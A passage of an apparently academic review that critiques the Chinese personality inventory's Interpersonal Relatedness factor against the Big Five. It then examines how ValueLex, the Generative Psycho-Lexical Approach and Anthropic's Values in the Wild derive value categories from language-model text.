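| Managers, five factors | 459.82 | 142 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Hawaii, six factors | 400.50 | 137 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Hawaii, five factors | 487.46 | 142 | 0.80 | 0.095 |

Six factors fitted better than five in both samples. The chi-square difference was 98.65 for the managers and about 87 for the Hawaiian students, with five extra parameters for the correlations between the sixth factor and the other five. If those parameters were useless, the expected difference would be about five. Strictly, this comparison is valid only when the smaller model is a special case of the larger one, and here it is not, because the five-factor model spreads the four scales over three different factors. The Akaike information criterion does not need that condition. It adds two points to chi-square for each estimated parameter, and six factors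 still score better by about 89 points for the managers and 77 for the Hawaiian students.

However, neither pattern fits well. All four CFI values are below 0.90, the looser of the usual cut-offs. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026), a review of 233 publications, gives a CFI above 0.85 only a "low" rating for structure, and the Hawaiian result is below 0.85. Personality questionnaires tend to fit poorly in confirmatory analysis because it allows each measure to load on only one factor, while real scales usually relate to several. The results therefore support the claim that six factors describe the answers better than this particular set of five, but they do not show that six is the right number.

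The five-factor rival was also weaker than it needed to be. Cheung and colleagues based it on an exploratory analysis of the Hawaiian data, in which flexibility loaded mostly on openness. Among the managers, flexibility was almost unrelated to openness and strongly related to low conscientiousness, so some of the difference of 98.65 comes from assigning flexibility to the wrong factor. In Hawaii the rival fit worse even though it was based on the same answers. But there too, all four Chinese scales loaded on two factors, and the rival allowed each only one.

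The exploratory results for the managers are more convincing. When the team forced the managers' answers into five factors, face, harmony and renqing stayed together as a separate factor and agreeableness broke up, whereas among the Hawaiian students the Big Five stayed intact and the Chinese scales scattered among them. Interpersonal Relatedness was therefore clearly distinct in the Chinese sample and less so in Hawaii.

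### How much of each scale the Big Five explain

Cheung and colleagues also regressed each of the four Chinese scales on the Big Five. A high R² would mean that a scale is redundant. The values were mostly low, and they concluded that the Big Five could not account for the factor.

A low R² can also come from an unreliable scale, since no predictor can explain random error. Alpha estimates the share of a scale's variance that is not random error, so dividing R² by alpha gives the share of the reliable variance that the Big Five explain. For renqing among the managers, R² is 0.08 and alpha is 0.55, so the Big Five explain about 15% of the reliable variance. For flexibility, R² is 0.31 and alpha is 0.49, so they explain about 63%.

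| Scale | Students, R² | Managers, R² | Managers, alpha | Managers, share of reliable variance | Hawaii, R² | Hawaii, share of reliable variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 12% | 0.14 | 23% |
| Renqing | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 15% | 0.14 | 26% |
| Face | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 19% | 0.35 | 54% |
| Flexibility | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 63% | 0.20 | 33% |

The four scales are not equally distinct. The Big Five leave harmony and renqing mostly unexplained in both corrected samples. Among the managers, they explain well over half of the reliable variance in flexibility, mainly through conscientiousness. This isn't surprising, since one flexibility item is about insisting on detailed plans and schedules at work, which a Western questionnaire would count as a sign of conscientiousness. In Hawaii, neuroticism and low openness explain about half of face.

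These corrected figures are still too low, because the Big Five scales also contain random error (their alphas among the managers ranged from 0.62 to 0.79). Correcting for this could bring the explained share of flexibility close to 90%, but would probably leave most of renqing unexplained.

A short imported questionnaire also makes it easier for a local scale to look new. The Big Five explained 30% of the variance in harmony among the students, who took the 240-item questionnaire, and only 8% among the managers, who took the 60-item one. The groups differ in age and occupation, so questionnaire length may not be the only reason for the gap. Someone testing a local value scale should use the longest version of the imported questionnaire that participants will tolerate.

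Low overlap with the Big Five is also weak evidence that a scale is culturally specific. A scale measuring interest in football would probably have an R² near zero, and so would many narrow Western scales. Judging whether 15% is low requires knowing how much variance the Big Five explain in other scales of similar length, including some from the Chinese inventory that nobody considers specifically Chinese.

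### Whether the extra factor predicts anything

The psychologist Timothy Church, who has compared local and imported inventories in several countries, argues that local measures should show incremental validity, meaning that researchers should learn something from them that they could not learn from imported ones. This is reasonable, since a new inventory takes years of work and its results are hard to compare with those from other countries.

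Cheung and colleagues answer with several studies by members of their group and its associates. In a study of college students in two Chinese societies, Jian-xin Zhang and Michael Bond predicted filial piety from the Big Five and from items in the Chinese inventory. Neuroticism and low openness predicted it, and harmony and renqing items still contributed after the researchers controlled for the Big Five. In other work, people who scored higher on harmony trusted those close to them more, while people who scored higher on renqing trusted strangers less. Items from the four scales also helped predict which managers would use gentle persuasion to influence others.

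The result about trust is particularly useful because it helps distinguish the category from general agreeableness, which would predict more trust in everyone. Someone who thinks of social life as an exchange of favours among people who know each other has a reason to be wary of strangers.

Filial piety is a weaker test because the predictor and the outcome overlap in content. On one harmony item, respondents say whether they strongly support the principle that a family living in harmony will prosper. Anyone who values filial piety will probably agree, so part of the prediction comes from asking about nearly the same belief twice. A better outcome would be something people do, such as how often they visit their parents.

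Most of these outcomes were also self-reports. In a study of students working on group projects, scores on the Chinese scales correlated −0.60 with students' own ratings of their silence in communication, but only −0.26 with other people's ratings of it. Some of the difference may be because other students see only part of someone's behaviour, but some is probably because the same person filled in both questionnaires.

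A local scale can also improve prediction without measuring anything new. Suppose an imported and a local scale measure the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.60, and the trait correlates 0.50 with some outcome. The imported scale alone gives an R² of 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. Using both scales reduces random error, as doubling the number of items would, and raises the reliability to 0.75. R² is then 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, an increase of almost 0.04 with no new content. The alphas in the 2001 studies were about this low, so increments of a few percentage points are poor evidence of a new category. A simple control is to test whether the local scale adds more than a second imported scale of the same length.

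Sheppard and colleagues set stricter thresholds. They count an increase in R² of at least 0.15 as high incremental validity, 0.10 as moderate and anything less as low. They rate the incremental validity of the revised Chinese inventory as high, but report that harmony explained only a little extra variance in life satisfaction in the version for adolescents.

A related objection comes from a 1993 study in which Michelle Yik and Bond compared local and imported trait terms in Hong Kong. The imported dimensions explained a large part of the variance in the local ones, and the two sets predicted other measures about equally well. That would favor the imported list, because researchers elsewhere already use it. But Yik and Bond pointed out that the two sets might still "cut the social-perceptual world differently". Sets that predict equally well could therefore still be useful for different purposes.

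This reply is partly right because, as Harris argued about rival rules, equal prediction gives no ground for calling either list more real. But lists that predict one outcome equally well may not predict others equally well. Researchers should choose outcomes for which the two lists make different predictions, such as trust in strangers, and report the cases in which the local list did no better.

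### Openness: a blind spot or a real difference

No scales in the Chinese inventory loaded on openness. Cheung and colleagues considered whether openness matters less in describing Chinese people or whether the compilers had missed it. The compilers had collected descriptions from daily life, where openness may not stand out, and they may have regarded it as a matter of intellect rather than personality.

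Some evidence suggested that the imported openness scales did not work well in China. Among the students, the alpha for openness was 0.53, the lowest of the Big Five. Two of its six facets, actions and values, had alphas of 0.10 and 0.29, so the items in each had little in common. But the feelings, aesthetics and fantasy facets did form a factor, and among the managers, openness stayed clearly separate even when the team forced the data into five factors. Chinese respondents evidently do differ consistently in openness. Their answers therefore suggest a blind spot, but cannot show whether people in China would use openness to describe one another.

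The team then looked for local forms of openness. In *Relevance of openness as a personality dimension in Chinese culture*, Cheung, Cheung and colleagues wrote six culturally relevant openness scales, added them to the revised inventory, and gave it to a representative sample of 1,911 adults in China and Hong Kong. The new scales merged with the existing factors instead of forming an openness factor.

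*Short Forms of the Cross-Cultural (Chinese) Personality Assessment Inventory* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists the revised inventory's 28 personality scales under four factors. Novelty, diversity, divergent thinking and aesthetics are under Social Potency, along with leadership and extraversion. Interpersonal tolerance is under Accommodation, which covers acceptance of oneself and others, and social sensitivity is under Interpersonal Relatedness.

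Both explanations were partly right. The original compilers had left out material on openness that local sources could supply, but when the team added it, it did not group as Western models predict. In a Chinese online sample of 330 people, Zhou and colleagues found that a short Big Five measure of openness correlated 0.66 with Social Potency and only about 0.11 with Interpersonal Relatedness. People who described themselves as open to new ideas also tended to describe themselves as outgoing and as leaders.

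Two smaller studies complicate this account. *The Structure of Chinese Openness and It Criterion-Related Validity*, a conference poster by Hsu and Chuang (2023), reports preliminary findings that Chinese openness, especially its interpersonal aspect, was related to divergent thinking (producing many different ideas) but not to intelligence. By contrast, *Openness to experience* (2014) presents a short openness questionnaire made up of the items that were most consistent and worked equivalently among American undergraduates, Chinese undergraduates and Chinese business students. This shows that a comparable measure of openness is possible. But choosing items for equivalence removes those that the groups understand differently, so the scale cannot show what is distinctive about openness in either country.

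The Chinese team might never have noticed the gap without the imported questionnaire. They suggest that if Chinese researchers had dominated the field with their own inventory, the leading theory of personality would have merged conscientiousness with agreeableness, left out openness and included Interpersonal Relatedness. Local and imported lists should be checked against each other because either can miss a category that the other includes.

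The revision also changed Interpersonal Relatedness. Face, one of the four core scales in 2001, is now under Dependability, and Ah-Q mentality is under Accommodation. The factor now consists of renqing, harmony, thrift, traditionalism, discipline and social sensitivity. Of the four core scales, only renqing and harmony remain under their original names. The Big Five also explained these two least in the corrected figures for both samples. They are therefore the strongest candidates for a new category, while face needs a separate test.

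### Taking the Chinese inventory to other groups

To test whether Interpersonal Relatedness is specific to China, researchers have translated the revised inventory into English, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Dutch and Romanian. According to Zhou and colleagues, it still emerges as a separate factor in factor analyses of these translations. The four-factor structure has also reappeared in Chinese adults in Singapore, in a mixed Singaporean sample of Chinese, Malays and Indians, and in white American students.

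Lin and Church (2004) found the same four factors in Chinese Americans and European Americans. Asian Americans who had adopted fewer of the surrounding society's ways scored higher on one of these factors, Interpersonal Relatedness, than European Americans and more acculturated Asian Americans. One would expect this if the factor reflects Chinese norms that weaken in another society, though the factor also appears in people with no Chinese background.

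Hawaii was a less informative place to test this than it might appear, because at least 167 of the 273 students there had an Asian or mixed Asian background, including 80 with Japanese and 36 with Chinese backgrounds. Cheung and colleagues acknowledge that the strong Asian presence in Hawaiian culture might explain why the factor appeared.

South African samples provide a stronger test. Sheppard and colleagues describe one in which the four factors did not reappear but a distinct Interpersonal Relatedness factor did. A separate study with South African samples found problems in the English translation, such as negations, unfamiliar words and ideas with different connotations in different groups. The Interpersonal Relatedness factor may therefore be robust even where the inventory as a whole is not.

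A factor can also appear to replicate because researchers reuse its name. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Personality inventory for DSM-5 brief form(PID-5-BF) in Chinese students and patients*, gave 7,155 students and 451 patients a 25-item American questionnaire on personality problems. Six factors fitted better than the original five, and the researchers named the new one Interpersonal Relationships and linked it to the Chinese six-factor model. But only two items loaded on it, one about fear of being alone in life and one about craving attention. Neither concerns reciprocity, harmony or face, so the study does not replicate the Chinese factor.

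Even when the same factor appears in two groups, their average scores may not be comparable. Sheppard and colleagues searched English-language research from about 2004 to June 2024 and found no study testing whether the Chinese inventory is equivalent across cultures, except for one scale that measures physical symptoms. Zhou and colleagues tested their short forms on 11,137 Chinese residents and found good equivalence between men and women, but they did not test equivalence between countries. They also point out that earlier comparisons of average scores did not establish equivalence first. These include the finding that less acculturated Asian Americans score higher, which might partly reflect how they understood the questions.

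A locally derived inventory can reach equivalence across groups. The South African inventory reached scalar equivalence across four ethnic groups in South Africa and metric equivalence between Māori and European New Zealanders. Its six factors include a positive and a negative social-relational factor in place of agreeableness. In a sample of white South Africans, the positive factor predicted altruistic helping and empathy after accounting for the shared traits. In New Zealand, the inventory only slightly improved predictions of family orientation.

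### When a category is not unique to its culture

Local inventories do not always contain something new. Sheppard and colleagues report that the Big Five appeared to account for the culturally relevant traits in three Filipino inventories, although the article they found gave limited information about those inventories' quality. In Russia, 15 local items added to the NEO-PI-R provided no information beyond the Big Five. A critic could conclude that the Chinese result is an exception, or that it would disappear with better measures.

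The Filipino and Russian results show that a local category can fail the test, which matters because a method that passed every local list would seem too lenient. The results also fit the Chinese data, in which most of the inventory overlapped with the Big Five. But a null result depends on which items the compilers collected. Fifteen added items cover very little of Russian life, and a broad factor can account for a local scale while hiding a narrower distinction that matters in particular situations.

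A critic might also object that a supposedly local category was never emic if foreigners recognise it. The Japanese concept of *amae*, for example, means presuming on someone's indulgence, as a child does who makes unreasonable demands on a parent and trusts that the parent won't mind. English has no single word for it, and writers have often treated it as distinctively Japanese, but psychologists have found that people outside Japan recognise it when someone describes it to them.

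But, as Harris insisted, whether a category is emic depends on how it was derived. Amae is emic in Japan because Japanese speakers distinguish it in everyday language, whether or not Americans can recognise it from a description. An American questionnaire could still have left it out, because its writers had no word that prompted them to ask about it. Someone building a list of values should therefore ask whether the imported list lacks the category. The category need not be unique to one culture, and one that also applies elsewhere is more useful, because it can become a derived etic after separate studies in other cultures. Cheung and colleagues take this view of Interpersonal Relatedness, which is partly why they dropped the name Chinese Tradition.

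The hardest objection to answer is that newness depends on the anchor, the imported model used for comparison. The 2001 studies used only the Big Five. HEXACO, another personality model, has a sixth factor, honesty-humility, and researchers have found the same structure and loadings for its six factors in 16 languages. Interpersonal Relatedness might overlap with HEXACO more than with the Big Five. Even within the Big Five, the result depends on the method. The psychologist Robert McCrae and his co-authors have objected that the rotation used in many of these Asian studies is unsuitable for traits that form a circle, as some social traits do.

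The choice of anchor matters even more for a list of values. The Chinese inventory is a personality test, but several of its items express values. The harmony scale includes the statement that it is a virtue to tolerate everything, and the renqing scale includes a recommendation to be considerate of others. Such items will look new beside questions about being talkative or tidy, but they might look much less new beside Schwartz's conformity, tradition and security. The 2001 studies therefore cannot show that Schwartz's list lacks an equivalent of Interpersonal Relatedness, because no one in them completed a values questionnaire.

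The renqing scale is also too broad to show whether a category about favours is new. Its published items include using friends' connections to get things done, finding it hard to refuse requests, and avoiding indebtedness because favours are harder to return than money. The nephew who hires his cousin to repay his uncle would agree that favours are binding, but he may not think it best to avoid them. A value scale for his case would need separate items on repaying, granting and avoiding favours. Researchers could then give people both this scale and Schwartz's refined questionnaire of 19 values, whose items on security and face are the most likely to overlap with it. Researchers who claim that the category is new should name the questionnaire they tested it against.

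## Deriving categories from what language models write

Collecting value terms from a language model takes far less effort than interviewing people, because the model can produce as much text as needed. Since 2024, several teams have used this text to derive value categories for the models themselves. They followed the general method of the dictionary studies of human values, but used language models for most of the work that lexicographers, raters and psychologists did in those studies. The categories therefore depend partly on the words those models tend to use.

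### ValueLex: asking models for their value words

ValueLex, an early method that Biedma, Yi and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Human Norms* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. They assumed that the values that matter most to language models appear as single words in their output, as psycho-lexical researchers assume for people. They asked more than 30 models, most of them now obsolete, 15 questions in English, including one that requested "the words that most accurately represent your value system". They ran each model at several randomness settings and counted each combination of model and setting as a separate respondent. The 525 respondents produced 43,884 words, but only 197 different ones.

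The team used factor analysis to find words that tended to appear in the same answers, then regrouped them by meaning. GPT-4 named the groups, a step meant to keep the researchers' own biases out. The result has three dimensions with two parts each:

| Dimension | Parts | Sample words |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-Competent, User-Oriented | accuracy, knowledge, helpful, informative |
| Character | Social, Idealistic | empathy, friendliness, patriotism, freedom |
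| Integrity | Professional, Ethical | confidentiality, accessibility, unbiased, justice |

These headings resemble the criteria in an employee's annual appraisal, perhaps partly because of how the questions are worded. Eight of the 15 questions refer to the model as a language model. One, for example, asks which virtues it would hold in the highest regard "as an LLM". This wording may lead the model to name the virtues people expect of LLMs, just as someone asked which virtues matter to them as a nurse will probably name the ones people expect of nurses.

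Biedma and colleagues also ran the procedure on models that developers had not yet trained to act as assistants. These models had a much more varied vocabulary, using 564 different words in only 11,652. One of them continued the phrase "List your values:" with family, happiness, work, money, health, faith and friends, among others. The words fell into four dimensions that resemble the two oppositions of Schwartz's circle. One would expect this from a program that continues text, since people write lists like this. If the real insiders are the writers of the training text, as Farrell and colleagues' view implies, these models are the better informants, and Competence, Character and Integrity mostly describe what assistant training added.

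To score models on the three dimensions, the team adapted a 1950 psychological test in which people complete unfinished sentences. The adapted test used 50 openings, such as "My greatest worry is", and GPT-4 rated each completion from 0 to 6 on each value. On a small set of completions, the ratings agreed well with a human's (a weighted kappa of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). All the assistants leaned towards Competence, larger models more strongly. But the team had chosen and reworded the openings to bring out all the dimensions it had already found. For example, "Being transparent...", "Bias can..." and "Privacy to me..." invite completions about Integrity. The test can therefore compare models on these dimensions, but it is unlikely to reveal a missing one.

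Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, criticised ValueLex before proposing their own method. They objected that a model asked about itself may, as people do, give the answers that sound best. Three of Schwartz's ten values (achievement, self-direction and hedonism) had no close match among ValueLex's words, although all three appeared when models answered indirect questions. They also doubted that two values belong together just because models list them together. When they matched ValueLex's words to Schwartz's values, the pattern of words listed together mostly contradicted his circular arrangement of the values. Finally, they pointed out that changing the randomness settings does little to give a model different values.

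The last objection is the strongest, because the 525 respondents were made from only some 30 models and should not be counted as 525 independent ones. The comparison with Schwartz's circle is a weaker objection. Biedma and colleagues were looking for values that differ from human ones, so a mismatch with a theory of human values does not count against them. A better reason to distrust lists is that they reflect how models write lists. A model that has just written "honesty" may leave out "truthfulness" to avoid repeating itself. If so, the two words will rarely appear together, and the analysis will treat near-synonyms as unrelated.

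Even so, ValueLex comes closer than the later methods to using a model's own words, since the models supplied the terms without seeing a list. But language models are compliant informants, and nobody tested whether they would have accepted a different set of words just as readily.

### The Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach

The alternative that Ye and colleagues proposed, the Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach, takes its values from replies to questions about other things, so that the model mostly does not have to describe itself. It has five steps:

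1. **Extract statements.** A language model breaks existing replies into short statements that reflect values, such as a desire to take on a project independently. The replies came from collections of advice and from a dataset about AI safety.
2. **Name the values.** Another model, Kaleido, names the values behind each statement. With ValueLex's words added, this gave 127,407 labels, of which 1,183 were different.
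3. **Filter.** A program compares the labels by spelling and meaning. Where two overlap heavily, it keeps the more frequent one. Only 123 remained.
4. **Score.** A model writes one request for advice for each of the 123 values, and every subject answers all of them. A further model scores the answers on every value.
5. **Group.** Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, sorts the values into factors.

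Filtering removes about nine in ten labels, using frequency to choose which to keep. Ye and colleagues justify this by arguing that people and models mention important values more often. But if a reply about an uncle's help gets the rare label "repaying kindness", and the program classes it as close in meaning to a common label such as "giving", the rare label is removed. Someone building a local list should avoid merging labels this early.

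The plot used to choose the number of factors suggested five or six, and Ye and colleagues kept five because these were reliable. They also dropped some values to get a clearer pattern. Their full table has 92 of the 123 values, so they dropped 31 at this stage. The last column of the table below, which is not from their paper, gives the average correlation between values that each alpha implies if the values have similar spread.

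| Factor | Values | Sample loadings | Alpha | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | 43 | Equity 0.89, teamwork 0.87, democracy 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Risk-Taking | 24 | Challenge 0.81, boldness 0.80, stability −0.70 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Rule-Following | 15 | Realism 0.71, order 0.69, prudence 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Self-Competence | 6 | Confidence 0.60, impact 0.53, recognition 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
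| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity 0.71, evidence-based 0.65, logic 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

All five alphas pass the customary minimum of 0.70, but most of the differences between them come from the number of values in each category. Social Responsibility has the highest alpha because it contains 43 values, although these correlate with one another slightly less strongly than the four in Rationality, which has the lowest alpha.

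The procedure's list of 92 values also leaves out family, gratitude, loyalty and the repayment of a favour. Harmony is on the list, with a loading of 0.73 on Social Responsibility, alongside democracy, diversity and work-life balance. In the Chinese personality inventory, harmony meant contentment and avoiding conflict and was grouped with renqing, so the word probably covers different things in the two sources.

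### Where the subjects' differences came from

Factor analysis needs respondents who differ, so Ye and colleagues used instructions to create differences. They gave each of 33 models 21 profiling prompts, which are short texts about what the model should care about, and treated each of the 693 model-prompt combinations as a subject. One prompt only describes the model as a helpful assistant, and another concerns animal welfare. The other 19 are named after the 19 values in Schwartz's refined list. One of these describes an assistant that "desires obeying all rules and laws".

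Of the 693 subjects, 627 had instructions to act on one of Schwartz's values. This is a serious problem for a method meant to find a value system specific to language models. If some subjects are told to obey rules and others to seek an exciting life, a contrast between Rule-Following and Risk-Taking is to be expected. Ye and colleagues also report that the five factors form a circle, but the prompts came from Schwartz's theory, which already arranges values in a circle. No prompt told a model to repay favours. A value that the prompts leave out has less chance to vary between subjects, and values that barely vary cannot form a factor.

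Ye and colleagues also measured Schwartz's ten values in the same subjects, and the correlations fit this explanation. Risk-Taking correlates −0.78 with security and −0.72 with conformity, so it looks much like Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation. Self-Competence correlates 0.66 with achievement, and Social Responsibility correlates 0.65 with benevolence.

Rationality is the exception. Its highest correlation is 0.47, with universalism, and no profiling prompt included a request for logic or evidence, so it is the best candidate for something Schwartz's list lacks. The low correlation shows only that Schwartz's categories do not cover rationality, though Ye and colleagues take it as a sign that models differ from people, and mention that models are often more rational. A gap in Schwartz's list is the simpler explanation, because the German dictionary study also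 found a factor called intellectualism in people.

The 693 subjects are not independent either. They come from 33 models, seven of which are Qwen1.5 models of different sizes. Many more subjects share a prompt than would by chance in any human sample. Estimates from such data look more precise than they are, so anyone deriving categories from them has to correct for this.

### Five factors against Schwartz's values

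Ye and colleagues compared their list with Schwartz's ten values and with the four broader groups he sorts them into. The safety figures show how often the value scores correctly predicted which of two models is safer.

| Measure | Five new factors | Schwartz's four groups | Schwartz's ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
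| Safety prediction | 87% ± 9 | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that their system fits the data better. Its CFI is better, but at 0.68 it is far below even the loose cut-off of 0.90. Its RMSEA is slightly worse than that of both versions of Schwartz's system, and all three are above the loose cut-off of 0.08. None of the systems appears to describe these data well.

The test also favoured the new list. The test items were values from the new lexicon, and the team had already dropped those that did not fit the five factors clearly. To test Schwartz's theory, the team assigned the same items to his categories with an embedding model, a program that turns text into numbers so that similar meanings lie close together. Items such as efficiency, accessibility and evidence-based had to go into one of his categories whether or not they belonged there. A fairer test would also include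 items written for Schwartz's theory.

The ten-factor pattern fits far worse than the four-factor one, which suggests that something went wrong with the assignment or the analysis. Schwartz's ten values are roughly subdivisions of his four groups, so a pattern with ten correlated factors is more flexible and should fit about as well or better. Perhaps the program put the same word in different places in the two versions, or the analysis did not let the factors correlate. In either case, a CFI of 0.23 is poor evidence against the theory.

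Ye and colleagues built the factors of their own system on half of the data and tested them on the other half, which is good practice. But half of the 693 subjects is about 346, short of the 615 needed for their target of at least five data points for each of the 123 values. They made up the shortfall by bootstrapping, which resamples the same subjects and so adds no information. A random split would also have put the same models in both halves under different prompts.

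The safety test is more interesting because it compares the value scores with an outcome measured separately. A simple classifier learned to predict from two models' value scores which one had done better on a safety benchmark, so guessing would give 50%. The new list did best, but its 6-point lead over Schwartz's four groups is smaller than the spread of either result. Ye and colleagues list benchmark scores for only 17 models, and with so few, ten weights are harder to estimate than five. That alone could explain why Schwartz's ten values did worse than the four groups made from them. The new lexicon also drew partly on replies from a safety dataset, which should help it predict safety in particular.

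Two other results are less convincing. When the team used each list to train a model towards human preferences, the model trained with the new list scored 2.16 for helpfulness and the one trained with Schwartz's scored 2.13, with a somewhat larger gap for harmlessness. To show that the 123 values cover real life, the team took 512 real conversations with chatbots. Each involved 47.6 of the values on average, while none of Schwartz's ten values applied to 7% of them. A scorer that finds 48 relevant values in an average conversation is not selective, and even 123 randomly picked categories would cover more conversations than ten categories.

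Ye and colleagues describe their method as "agent-specific", meaning that it builds the list from the text of the agents under study. The statements do come from that text, but the later steps are largely imported. An outside model named the values, a frequency rule removed the unusual ones, and a theory of human values shaped the differences between subjects.

### Values in the Wild

Researchers wrote the questions for ValueLex, and a language model wrote the test questions for the Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead studied real conversations. They started with 700,000 from one week in February 2025, all with the company's chatbot, Claude. A model filtered out those with mainly factual answers, which left 308,210. Most of the replies came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

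*Values in the Wild* defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. This is broader than Schwartz's definition, which limits values to goals that apply across situations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and summarised every value the reply expressed in one to four words. If a user complains that a job does not match its description and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". Replies had four values on average, and there were 3,307 different values in total.

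A clustering program grouped these values by meaning, and a smaller Claude model described the groups and assigned each value to one. The process then grouped the groups, giving 266 clusters at the first level, 26 at the second and five at the top:

| Top-level group | Share of all value labels | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality, use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Rigour, logic, sound knowledge |
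| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community, respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security, ethical treatment |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, autonomy, self-expression |

Huang and colleagues specified in advance that there would be five groups at the top and four levels in all. They then read every cluster and rewrote names that seemed unclear or inaccurate. This is a reasonable method, but it makes the five groups a convenient summary, and there is less reason to treat them as natural divisions than there is for even a weak factor.

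Individual values are more informative. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Three quarters of the values, including filial piety, each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of conversations, or about 120. The list also distinguishes between situations. For example, it has separate entries for the autonomy of patients, learners, teams and individuals, which Schwartz would put in one category, self-direction.

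Huang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness because its developer trained it to be helpful, although it may also understand the values behind a reply better than another model would. It can mistake the content of a reply for a value, so if a user asks for a prayer, it may record "religious devotion" as one of Claude's values. The labels are short English keywords even when the conversation was in another language, which may underrepresent some cultures.

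"Values in the Wild" compares its taxonomy with the three principles behind Claude's training (helpful, honest and harmless) and finds a good match. The paper takes this as evidence that the training worked. But the model that named the values had gone through the same training, so it would probably have described the replies in these terms anyway. Having another company's model name the values in the same conversations would have helped to separate the two explanations.

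Six people checked Claude's labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They thought of values themselves, then judged whether Claude's labels covered them. The labels matched their judgement 98.8% of the time, but nobody tested how far the reviewers agreed with each other. This check catches plainly wrong labels, but it would not catch a reasonable set of labels that divides values differently from the way the user would.

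One of their sample conversations, from a public dataset, shows the difference. A user wants proof that currency trading is haram (forbidden in Islam). The chatbot presents both sides and suggests consulting a qualified scholar. The extractor labels the reply "epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality, deference to expertise". These labels are all defensible, but a practising Muslim might see the advice as the familiar religious practice of asking a scholar for a ruling, called *istiftāʾ* in Arabic. The label "deference to expertise" would apply equally well to advice to see a tax consultant.

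Two privacy measures make it harder to find such local meanings afterwards. The system dropped any value that occurred in only one or a few conversations, and the dropped values could include the most local ones. No human could read the conversations behind a label, so a speaker of Arabic or Igbo cannot check whether the English keyword was a good translation.

### Where the extracting model's vocabulary comes in

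All three methods depend on a language model, or on software trained on large amounts of text, at several points:

| Step | ValueLex | Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach | Values in the Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | Answers to English questions | English replies and ValueLex's words | Claude conversations in many languages |
| Who names the values | The models, with GPT-4 helping to pick out value words | Kaleido | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in English |
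| Who merges them | Factor analysis, then an embedding model | Spelling and embedding comparison | An embedding model and Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Who names the final groups | GPT-4 | Probably the researchers | Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the researchers |

Naming is the most important step. For example, a reply might recommend hiring a cousin because his father once paid the user's university fees, and the extracting model has to label that reason in a few words. It can write "reciprocity" or "gratitude", which is an advantage over a scorer who must choose from Schwartz's ten values. But it might also write "family loyalty", which would fit a reply without any past favour equally well, and the label would then omit the favour before any analysis begins.

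Merging similar labels can lose what a good label captured. An embedding model places "reciprocity" near the words it usually appears with in the model's training text. If those words are "mutual respect" and "fairness", the value ends up in a cluster about equal treatment, though hiring a cousin to repay his father is closer to the opposite of equal treatment. A researcher who puts *xiàoshùn* and *bào'ēn* under "family obligation" loses distinctions in a similar way, but software can do this without anyone noticing.

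The same applies when the text comes from people. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) builds a hierarchy of values from the bottom up, using the advice people give in four Reddit advice forums. It repeats earlier warnings that such methods can reproduce the cultural biases in a model's training data, and calls for checks on stability and validity. A stability check shows whether the same categories appear again, so an extractor with a consistent bias would pass it.

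Using an extractor from the culture in question, such as a Chinese model for Chinese text, may not solve this problem. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered two value surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. Prompting in Chinese or assigning a Chinese persona changed this only slightly. The study relied on questionnaires, which have problems with equivalence, and answering a survey is a different task from naming the value behind a reply. A Chinese model might still use the word *rénqíng* where an American one writes "networking". But the result is a good reason to test an extractor rather than rely on where it was made.

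Planted values make it easy to test whether the extractor can detect a distinction that a community draws. Members of the community write, say, 30 replies in which repaying a favour is the reason for the advice, and 30 matched replies that give the same advice for another reason. The extractor then labels all 60. If it mentions reciprocity, gratitude or debt in 24 of the first set and 3 of the second, it can detect the distinction, and the builder can check whether a separate category for it survives the merging. If the two counts are about equal, the category's absence from the final list is no evidence about the model under study.

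### Lists that travel, and derivations in other languages

Lists derived from one model's text are quickly applied to other models. Anthropic used the 3,307 values from Claude to write dilemmas for twelve models, including some from other companies. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* describes an attempt to rank each model's values with the resulting data, which predicted the models' behaviour in some cases but not consistently. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) uses the 266 first-level clusters, rewritten in a standard format. The researchers chose them because they are fairly specific but few enough to work with. These are sensible reasons, but in Berry's terms, a list that describes Claude is an imposed etic for any other model until somebody checks whether that model's text would have produced similar categories.

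In a follow-up to *Values in the Wild*, Anthropic compared the values Claude expresses in the 20 languages its users write in most. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a commentary on the study, reports that the researchers condensed the earlier list to 339 values and labelled each conversation with those present. The researchers had roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of language and model. According to The Decoder, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, and four main dimensions captured only about 15% of the variation left after controlling for task, topic and the user's own values. The researchers tested for language bias in the labelling but could not fully rule it out.

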